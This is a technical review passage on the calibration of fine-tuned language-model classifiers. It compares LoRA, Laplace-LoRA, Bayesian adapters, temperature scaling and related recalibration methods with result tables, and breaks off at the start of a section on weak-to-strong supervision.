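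Overconfidence also depends on how much the model can learn from the labels. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and NLL before and after training an adapter. On Boolean circuit problems, accuracy rose from 39% to 84% and NLL fell from 2.01 to 0.29. On mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy rose only from 50% to 51%, while NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76. The model presumably learned its training examples without learning much that applied to new problems. But a model can become overconfident even when it learns something useful. On the small Winogrande set, accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, yet NLL also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61.

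The evidence on rank is weak because these experiments don't vary rank alone. A higher rank lets the adapter fit the training examples more easily, but the logits can still grow even at a low rank.

Unlike in an ordinary layer, weight decay in an adapter moves the model back towards its pretrained weights, because shrinking $A$ and $B$ shrinks their product. When He and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights, they found that decay towards the pretrained weights lowered ECE. The usual amounts may be too small to matter, though. Samplawski and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 with the AdamW optimizer, which at every step multiplies each weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 5,000 steps of this decay would shrink the weights by only 0.5% in total. In their experiments, adapters trained with this decay were still less well calibrated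 than Bayesian ones when the training set was small. Stronger decay would help only if the pretrained model is well calibrated.

### How Laplace-LoRA works

Clarté and colleagues' Bayesian classifier averages predictions over all plausible sets of weights. This is impractical for a whole language model, but an adapter has only a few million weights. Yang and colleagues developed Laplace-LoRA to approximate this average over the adapter's weights after ordinary fine-tuning.

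The method begins with a prior, an assumption about the adapter weights before training. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$, which expresses the same preference for small weights as weight decay does. After fine-tuning has found the weights $\hat\theta$, Laplace-LoRA treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around them:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

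Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions on the training inputs change with the weights. The variance is small in weight directions that strongly affect these predictions, because the data determine the weights closely there, and it stays near $1/\lambda$ in directions that hardly affect them.

For 4.5 million weights, $F$ would have about 20 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore ignores connections between layers and approximates each layer's part of $F$ by combining two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. One of these can still be as large as the original weight matrix, so the method stores a low-rank version of it.

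For a new input $x$, the method assumes that the logits $f$ change in a straight line as the weights move. If $J$ contains the slopes of the logits with respect to the adapter weights, the logits are then also normally distributed:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\hat\theta}(x), \; J \Sigma J^{\top}\bigr)$$

The last step is to draw many sets of logits from this distribution, apply the softmax to each and average the probabilities.

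With two classes, a standard approximation shows what the averaging does. If the logit difference has mean $z$ and variance $v$, the average probability of the first class is about

$$\sigma\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

With $z = 5$, confidence is 0.993 when $v$ is 0, about 0.96 when $v$ is 4 and about 0.82 when $v$ is 25. The divisor works like a temperature that varies between inputs. If $v$ were the same for every input, Laplace-LoRA would offer little beyond temperature scaling. Its potential advantage is that it corrects more for inputs whose logits depend on weights that the training data did not determine well.

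Yang and colleagues chose the remaining setting, $\lambda$, without held-out data by maximizing an estimate of the probability of the training labels, averaged over all plausible weights. With $\lambda$ chosen this way, ECE fell from 31.2% to 2.1% on the small Winogrande set, from 23.0% to 7.4% on the medium one and from 16.1% to 6.4% on OpenBookQA. Accuracy changed by at most about one point on each of the six tasks.

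### Bayesian adapters against temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs held-out labels, so in a second experiment Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples and used the other 20% to fit either the temperature or $\lambda$. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, later added two methods that learn a distribution over the adapter weights during training. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in $A$. Their own method, Bayesian-LoRA, generates both $A$ and $B$ from small random matrices whose distribution it learns. The table gives ECE in percent, with NLL in brackets.

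| Task | Standard LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 (2.75) | 12.8 (0.68) | 7.8 (0.66) | 9.4 (0.63) | 4.9 (0.79) |
| ARC-C | 26.1 (1.64) | 4.6 (0.90) | 7.5 (0.86) | 9.6 (0.78) | 9.2 (0.77) |
| ARC-E | 8.9 (0.54) | 4.7 (0.43) | 3.4 (0.41) | 3.6 (0.40) | 5.3 (0.38) |
| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 (2.43) | 6.3 (0.58) | 4.8 (0.55) | 3.0 (0.54) | 3.0 (0.62) |
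| OpenBookQA | 9.8 (0.71) | 7.2 (0.67) | 3.5 (0.62) | 3.8 (0.50) | 5.7 (0.49) |
| BoolQ | 7.4 (0.43) | 2.5 (0.35) | 1.9 (0.34) | 1.4 (0.31) | 2.1 (0.29) |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement. Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks and a lower NLL on all six, but its NLL was never more than 0.05 lower. BLoB's advantage in NLL was larger on some tasks, partly because it was more accurate. On OpenBookQA, for example, it was 81.5% accurate and the temperature-scaled model was 77.7% accurate. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four tasks and a higher ECE on two.

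On the small Winogrande set, simply giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have produced a lower NLL, between 0.60 and 0.64, than each of these methods did. The methods reduced overconfidence on this set, but their confidence was still a poor indicator of which answers were wrong.

The comparison with Bayesian-LoRA is not quite fair. Lin and colleagues appear to have reused Yang and colleagues' results for temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA, since the numbers match. Yang and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but Lin and colleagues trained Bayesian-LoRA with label smoothing of 0.1. Some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage could therefore come from label smoothing.

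Laplace-LoRA can also train on all the labels, whereas temperature scaling has to hold some back. Yang and colleagues tested temperature scaling with held-out labels in one experiment and Laplace-LoRA with all the labels in another. Across the two experiments, Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on four tasks and a higher one on two. The clearest gain was on the small Winogrande set, where ECE was 2.1% with Laplace-LoRA and 12.8% with temperature scaling. However, the temperature-scaled runs could use their held-out labels to choose when to stop training, while the Laplace-LoRA runs stopped at a fixed step.

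Results from a simpler version of Laplace-LoRA, which models uncertainty only in the output layer's adapter, suggest that much of the benefit comes from fitting one number, $\lambda$, on held-out data. With $\lambda$ set from the training data, ECE on the medium Winogrande set was 22.6%, barely lower than with standard LoRA. With $\lambda$ fitted on held-out labels, ECE was 3.8%, lower than with the full method.

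Samplawski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and found temperature scaling competitive with BLoB and with a method that adds random noise to a finished adapter. The larger models were more accurate and better calibrated even with standard LoRA, which is more evidence against blaming overconfidence on size. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on increasingly large Winogrande sets, the Bayesian methods lost their advantage. They recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier, even though several of them had developed one of the Bayesian methods in the benchmark.

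Bayesian adapters could still be more useful on unfamiliar inputs, where it should matter most that their correction varies between inputs. Lin and colleagues report results for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. Standard LoRA had ECEs of 34% to 38% on these questions. Temperature scaling reduced them to between 16% and 23%, Laplace-LoRA to between 13% and 24%, and Bayesian-LoRA to between 11% and 20%. The temperature-scaled ECEs varied by about five points between runs, so many of these differences are uncertain. Samplawski and colleagues found that adding noise to medical images made models with Bayesian adapters less certain about their wrong answers, as it should, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

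The benchmark's strongest evidence for Bayesian adapters came from a test of choosing which examples to label next. The researchers started with ten labelled examples of matching a plot to its equation, and repeatedly added the ten that the model seemed most likely to learn from. Most of the Bayesian methods achieved a lower NLL than standard LoRA and temperature scaling. Laplace-LoRA did not, possibly because it estimates $F$ poorly from so few examples.

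Bayesian adapters also need more computation or memory. In the benchmark, the methods that draw random weights ran the whole model ten times for each prediction, and Laplace-LoRA needed much more memory than the others on large models. Temperature scaling needs almost no extra computation or memory to make a prediction.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Some language models are overconfident before anyone fine-tunes them as classifiers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models (pretrained only) with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice exam questions, reading the answers from label tokens. The base models had ECEs of 4% to 10%. The instruction-tuned versions, prompted in the usual chat format, were all more accurate but had ECEs of 11% to 42%.

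To test whether the chat format was responsible, they also gave the instruction-tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models. Instruction tuning alone raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration to training on human preferences, which fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found on open-ended questions.

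Like Wang and colleagues, Estienne et al. started from instruction-tuned models, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the overconfidence they found. But LLaMA2-7B, a base model, also became severely overconfident in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so adapters can produce overconfidence without prior instruction tuning. Fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same labels would show how much the starting point matters.

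### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A short period of supervised fine-tuning can improve the calibration of a model that is already overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues started from Qwen3 models with ECEs close to their error rates. They trained one set of adapters with cross-entropy on the correct labels and another with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right. The table gives accuracy on commonsense questions, with ECE in brackets, both in percent.

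| Model size | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Modified reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5 (29.9) | 68.6 (7.4) | 73.7 (24.4) | 73.7 (16.0) |
| 4 billion | 77.0 (21.0) | 79.1 (8.8) | 81.8 (17.0) | 79.2 (12.9) |
| 8 billion | 80.5 (16.8) | 81.3 (6.0) | 83.8 (14.8) | 82.4 (10.6) |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced ECE but improved accuracy only a little. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, but ECE stayed above 90% of the error rate and fell mainly because the models made fewer errors. The results for content moderation were similar. Supervised fine-tuning also gave lower ECEs on two datasets not used for training.

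The reward gives the model no reason to report honest probabilities. Suppose that 90% of the inputs in a group belong to the first of two classes, and that the model chooses this class with probability $p$. Its average reward is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.9$.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because only the models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues found that reasoning makes the final answer look certain. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before training, and in 95% to nearly 100% of these the final answer had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the reasoning with text from another question that supported a different answer, the models switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with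 a probability close to 1. The probability of the answer token therefore mostly reflects which answer the reasoning supports, not how likely that answer is to be correct.

Their modified method applies cross-entropy to the answer token. If the answer is right, the target is 1 for that answer. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. This lowered ECE without giving up most of the gain in accuracy, but the targets themselves are too high. If the model is right with probability $q$ and there are $K$ options, the best confidence under this loss is

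$$q + \frac{1 - q}{K}$$

For a content filter that classifies messages as safe or unsafe with 88% accuracy, this is 0.94, six points above its accuracy. The filters in the experiment had accuracies of 88% to 90% and ECEs of 7% to 9%, so the targets could account for most of the remaining calibration error.

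## Whether one temperature repairs the probabilities

Dividing LLaMA2-7B's logits by a single number, the temperature $T$, gave most of the improvement in calibration that Bayesian adapters gave. Fitting $T$ doesn't change the network's weights and takes a fraction of a second once the logits are available, so it is usually the first repair to try.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has five steps:

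1. Set aside labelled examples that the classifier does not train on.
2. Run the finished classifier on them once and store the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest average NLL on these examples.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by this $T$ before applying the softmax.
5. Compare confidence with accuracy on other labelled examples, which played no part in fitting $T$.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that the method also works when only the probabilities are available, because

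$$\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two classes, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so $T = 2$ takes their square root. A confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A confidence of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 0.875. The higher confidence falls by fewer points, but its implied error rate grows by a larger factor, from 2% to 12.5% rather than from 10% to 25%.

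The best $T$ is easy to find because the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best $T$, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the average loss that would result if the rescaled probabilities were exactly right. Matching this one average doesn't ensure calibration at every level of confidence.

Fitting $T$ fails when the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. Raising confidence then always lowers the loss, so the best $T$ is zero and every later answer gets a confidence of 1. This can easily happen with few examples. When Khan and Misri trained on 5% of their data, they had 14 messages for refitting the temperatures, and a classifier with 90% accuracy gets all 14 right 23% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above. Another remedy is to mix a small share of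 the uniform distribution into the rescaled probabilities.

Poor software can also miss the best $T$. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) compared several implementations of temperature scaling in 1,365 experiments (7 models on 65 tabular datasets, with three test splits of each dataset). The code that Guo and colleagues had published often stopped short of the best $T$ and raised the NLL by 0.028 on average, while a better search lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues' code no longer has this fault, but older comparisons that relied on it may have made temperature scaling look worse than it is.

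### Guo and colleagues' comparison

Temperature scaling became the standard method after Guo and colleagues compared it with more flexible ones in 2017. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the original logits, plus an offset. Histogram binning replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. The table gives ECE in percent on test data.

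| Task and network | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Bird species, 50-layer ResNet | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | – | 4.36 |
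| News posts, three-layer network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Reuters news, three-layer network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Film reviews in five grades, recurrent network | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.49%. Matrix scaling has $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes, so it fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it had only 110 parameters and did almost as well as temperature scaling. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it did not converge.

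Temperature scaling had less of an advantage on text. It only halved the ECE on news posts, and histogram binning did slightly better there and on the film reviews. On Reuters news, there was hardly any calibration error to remove.

Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling gave nearly every class the same multiplier, and concluded that a network's miscalibration is simple enough to correct with one number. But the ECE in the table is calculated using only the probability of the predicted class, so it does not measure errors in how a network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

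### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds offsets has this property. Vector scaling, matrix scaling and histogram binning can all change the predicted class.

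With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, and discrimination stays the same.

With three or more classes, the ranking can change. Consider two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, 0, −5 | 0.767 | 0.627 |

The first input has the higher confidence at $T = 1$, but the second does at $T = 2$. The order changes because the first input has two runner-up classes that both gain probability as the temperature rises, while the second has only one serious runner-up, and its third class remains unlikely even at $T = 2$. Someone who keeps only the most confident answers may therefore keep a different set after temperature scaling, with more or fewer mistakes. Berta and colleagues note that temperature scaling can change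 the AUROC on tasks with more than two classes.

### Calibration error and refinement error

How much recalibration can achieve depends on how the loss divides into calibration error and refinement error. Take all the inputs that receive the same list of probabilities $f(X)$, and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among them. For any proper loss, the average loss is then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(f(X), C)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

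With cross-entropy, $d$ is the extra loss from predicting $f(X)$ when the true frequencies are $C$:

$$d(p, c) = \sum_k c_k \ln \frac{c_k}{p_k}$$

The term $e(C)$ is the entropy of the true frequencies, $-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$. This loss remains even when the probabilities match those frequencies. It is zero only if all inputs that receive the same probabilities belong to the same class.

Berta and colleagues prove that no recalibration method can reduce refinement error, because recalibration only processes the classifier's outputs and can't add information about the inputs. It can increase refinement error by giving the same output to inputs that had different outputs before. Temperature scaling does not do this, because reversing the scaling recovers the original probabilities, even when the scaling has changed the ranking of inputs by confidence.

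Recalibration methods can therefore score well on ECE while destroying information. In an extreme example from *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), replacing every output with the overall class frequencies makes a classifier almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart. In the benchmark's nearly 2,000 experiments, methods that sort probabilities into bins often improved ECE while making the Brier score worse, so the benchmark ranks methods by how much they lower a proper loss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies recalibrating language models used as judges, also treats ECE as secondary to proper losses.

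### Recalibrating after training or preventing overconfidence

If recalibration after training can remove calibration error with little computation, training should perhaps concentrate on refinement error. Berta and colleagues propose fitting a temperature on the validation set after every epoch, recording the loss that remains, and keeping the network from the epoch where that loss was lowest, even if the network was far too confident before the temperature was applied.

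They tested this on image networks trained for 300 epochs, holding back a tenth of the training images for validation. The table shows the average test NLL over ten runs for three ways of choosing the epoch. They applied temperature scaling to every network afterwards, so the differences come from the choice of epoch.

| Images and network | Lowest validation loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest loss after scaling |
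|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| House numbers, 18-layer ResNet | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| House numbers, wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new rule lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on house numbers. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-10 but raised the loss on house numbers.

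The rule also needs a fairly large validation set. On tabular data, its advantage became clear only with about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them for validation, and results on smaller datasets were erratic. Many fine-tuned classifiers have only a few thousand labels in all. Berta and colleagues suggest that the rule could help with fine-tuning large pretrained models but did not test this.

Other researchers prefer to prevent overconfidence during training, with methods such as weight decay, label smoothing or focal loss. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review both approaches in *h-calibration* and favour recalibration. They object that changing the training method means retraining a network that may already be in use, often lowers accuracy, and has no proven link to measures of calibration. But they also criticize existing recalibration methods, many of which can change the predicted class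 or depend on arbitrary settings such as the number of bins. They argue that even cross-entropy can overfit when used to fit a correction, and propose a different objective. The risk of overfitting should be greatest for corrections with many parameters.

Another argument against preventing overconfidence during training is that the benefit may disappear after recalibration. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Deng-Bao Wang, Lei Feng and Min-Ling Zhang, who found that changing the training loss could improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. This makes sense if the new loss mainly keeps the logits small, because dividing by a temperature can shrink them after training.

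Prevention has a clearer advantage when it also helps the network generalize. Joo and Chung's penalty on the logits lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 and also raised accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. Prevention may also work better on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a version of Mistral-7B that training on human preferences had made overconfident. On out-of-domain questions, temperature scaling left the model's most confident answers overconfident, while a training method called CALM brought confidence close to accuracy at nearly every level. CALM slightly reduced the model's scores on general language tests.

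Preventing overconfidence during training still requires held-out labels to choose the amount of weight decay or label smoothing. It is also easy to combine with temperature scaling. The fairest way to compare training methods would be to fit a temperature to each trained network and then compare the networks' losses on new data.

### Methods with more parameters

Matrix scaling failed on CIFAR-100 because it had too many parameters for the held-out data, so penalties on those parameters might make it useful. *Structured Matrix Scaling* proposes such a method, SMS, which first applies temperature scaling, then adds a multiplier and an offset for each class and weights that let one class's logit affect another's. Penalties hold all these additions close to zero. The penalties are stronger with more classes and weaker with more held-out examples, so with little data the method stays close to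 plain temperature scaling. A simpler version, SVS, leaves out the weights between classes.

The table shows how much each method lowered the NLL on test data. A negative number means that the loss rose.

| Data and model | Temperature | SVS | SMS | Matrix scaling without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, average of 1,365 experiments | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.021 | −0.064 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
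| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.608 | −35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.273 | −8.2 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 0.047 | 0.049 | – | – |

For the badly overconfident ResNet on CIFAR-100, a single temperature achieved 99% of the improvement that SMS did. SMS's extra parameters helped LeNet much more, doubling the improvement from temperature scaling. LeNet was only mildly overconfident, so most of its calibration error must have varied between classes, which a single temperature can't correct. On tabular data, SMS lowered the loss by about 40% more than temperature scaling did, but all the improvements were small. Most of those models had stopped training at their lowest validation loss, so they probably had little overconfidence left to correct.

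*CalArena* compares dozens of methods by win rate, the average share of rival methods that a method beats in an experiment. On image tasks with more than two classes, SMS had a win rate of nearly 0.95, compared with less than 0.2 for no correction. On two-class tasks with older kinds of tabular model, the best methods reached only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no correction.

For two-class tasks in general, the best methods were quadratic scaling, beta calibration and Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds an offset. The offset helps when a classifier favours one class too much. Quadratic scaling also adds a squared term. *Structured Matrix Scaling* shows that this term can be necessary, because the correct adjustment to logistic regression is quadratic in the logit when each class follows a normal distribution with a different spread.

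The benchmark does not include language models, so it is uncertain how much these methods would improve fine-tuned text classifiers. Estienne et al. found that a single temperature worked best after fine-tuning with adapters, but they did not try SMS.

### Overconfidence that varies between inputs

Using a single temperature assumes that all the logits are too large by the same factor. Berta and colleagues prove that a single temperature can remove calibration error completely in a simple case, where a linear classifier separates two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread. Real classifiers may need different corrections for different inputs.

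Classifier B from the opening example needs different temperatures at different confidence levels. In a two-class task, its answers at 0.99 confidence, which make up 80% of the total, need a temperature of about 1.56, and its answers at 0.90 need about 2.59. The single temperature with the lowest NLL is about 1.67.

| | Original confidence | After scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
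| Second group | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The first group is now slightly underconfident, while the second is still nine points overconfident. NLL falls from 0.345 to 0.286, close to the refinement error of 0.281, but ECE falls only from 0.072 to 0.026. The fit gives most weight to the first group because it is larger and has larger logits. The resulting temperature is a poor compromise for anyone who mainly needs to know how much to trust the uncertain answers.

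A more flexible function of confidence could repair both groups. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. Hekler and colleagues tested both methods on six kinds of image network, using a form of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy. Both consistently gave lower ECEs than temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

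No function of the probabilities alone can correct the confidence when inputs with the same probabilities differ in accuracy. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.9 confidence to its predictions on messages from two sources, and is right on 95% of those from one source and 85% of those from the other. If the sources are equally common, the classifier is perfectly calibrated overall but five points off on each source. Correcting this requires information about the input beyond its probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro mention several methods in which a small network sets a temperature for each input, and Bayesian adapters also vary their correction by input. These methods have more parameters to fit, so they need more data or stronger assumptions than a single temperature.

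### Shifted data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later classify. If they don't, the fitted temperature may be too low, as it was for BERT on HellaSWAG, or it may move the probabilities in the wrong direction.

Hekler and colleagues found examples of this among newer image networks, many of which are underconfident on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on those photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%. The team then tested the networks on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling still helped the newer networks at the two mildest levels, but at the two most severe levels it raised the EVA network's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

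Suppose, for example, that a two-class classifier has 80% confidence and 90% accuracy on familiar data. The best temperature, about 0.63, raises its confidence to 90%. On damaged images, its confidence before scaling is 75% but its accuracy is only 70%. The same temperature raises confidence to 85%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 15. Scaling removed the underconfidence that had partly offset the effect of the damage.

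The most direct solution is to fit the temperature on labelled examples from the new source. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) did this for classifiers moved to other social media platforms, with 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter. But retraining the classifier on such labels restored much more of its ability to tell the classes apart.

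In *Baszta* (2026), labels from the new source also helped a Polish safety classifier that decides separately whether a text belongs to each of several harmful categories. The paper measures these decisions by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For an early version of the classifier, Platt scaling fitted on familiar data raised the average F1 on a new domain only from 0.18 to 0.22. For a later version, temperatures and decision thresholds fitted on 172 texts from the new domain raised it from 0.603 to 0.699 on another 348 texts. The paper credits the temperatures, but because a temperature doesn't change the order of scores within a category, better thresholds alone could in principle have produced the same decisions. The result is therefore not good evidence about calibration.

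Without labels from the new source, correcting for the shift requires assumptions. One method gives more weight to old held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that this works only if the chance that a given kind of input belongs to each class is the same in both sources, and if the old examples cover every kind of input in the new one. Other methods assume that only the class frequencies have changed. If people use the same words differently on the new platform, neither approach's assumptions hold.

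### The number and accuracy of held-out labels

Even when the held-out examples come from a suitable source, the fitted temperature depends on how many mistakes the sample happens to contain. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.993, which corresponds to a logit difference of 5, and is right 90% of the time. The correct temperature is about 2.3. Among 50 held-out examples, the number of mistakes will be between 2 and 8 about nine times in ten, which gives temperatures from 1.6 to 3.0 and confidences from 0.96 down to 0.84. With 1,000 examples, the equally likely range of temperatures is about 2.1 to 2.5, which puts confidence within two percentage points of accuracy. Even the small sample would usually bring confidence closer to 0.90 than the original 0.993.

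More examples don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a two-class classifier is calibrated at a confidence of 0.95, and a tenth of the held-out labels are wrong at random. The classifier will appear to be right only 86% of the time, because $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$. Fitting then gives a temperature of about 1.6, which makes the calibrated classifier nine points underconfident.

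Wrong labels have the opposite effect if they repeat the classifier's mistakes, which can happen when another model with similar training supplies the labels. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and the labels match half of its mistakes, it appears to be right 95% of the time, and the fitted temperature leaves it overconfident.

### Labels on which people disagree

Some inputs have no single correct label. If 60% of people think one sentence follows from another and 40% don't, the majority label reflects only the first view. A classifier that always matches the majority on such pairs can give every answer a confidence of 1 and be perfectly calibrated against the majority labels. But its confidence would be 40 points too high as a forecast of what a randomly chosen person would say.

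Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters using CIFAR-10 images with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI with 100 judgments each. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then used the Brier score to test both against the human answers on examples not used to fit the second temperature.

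The temperature fitted to human answers was higher for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of about 1.3 for the image networks and 2.2 to 3.5 for the language models. Using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 on images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression gave similar results.

Some improvement was almost inevitable, since the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of target used in the test. The large improvements on sentence pairs also seem to have another cause. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the temperature fitted to single labels left an ECE of 24.1% on the MNLI pairs even when measured against the majority labels. A temperature fitted to majority labels on similar pairs should have done much better. The sentence pairs in the test are unusually ambiguous, and the examples used to fit the first temperature were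 probably easier, so some of the improvement comes from correcting for this difference in the data rather than from using the full spread of answers.

The effect of disagreement is clearer for DistilBERT on the SNLI pairs. The temperature fitted to human answers improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised the ECE against majority labels from 9.1% to 13.0%. No single temperature could be best for both targets, so the choice depends on whether the probabilities should predict the majority label or one person's answer.

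Dogah also argues that the problem grows with model size. On the SNLI pairs, the improvement in Brier score rose from 0.045 for DistilBERT to 0.053 for the large version of BERT. But accuracy fell from 75% to 53% between them, so size was not the only difference. On the MNLI pairs, the order was reversed, and the largest model improved least.

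## When a small supervisor's probabilities can be trusted

A small classifier can label far more text than people can, and a larger model can then learn from its labels. Some ways of using the small model's probabilities require calibration, but others require only discrimination and can work even if the small model is badly overconfident.

### How a weak supervisor trains a stronger model

Burns and colleagues studied this arrangement with pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family. They took 22 text datasets, turned each into a two-class task, and followed the same procedure for each:

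1. Split the examples into two halves, keeping examples that share a question together.
2. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of one half for two epochs.
3. Run the supervisor on the other half and record its probability for each class.
4. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on these probabilities instead of true labels.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done.

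They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true labels. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%. The largest students often had a PGR above 50%.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't learn all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by replacing the supervisor's errors with artificial ones. The student largely ignored random errors and became much more accurate than its labels, but it copied errors that followed a pattern it could easily learn. The most harmful labels are therefore probably confident mistakes with a simple cause, such as a misleading word.

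### What overconfidence does to each use

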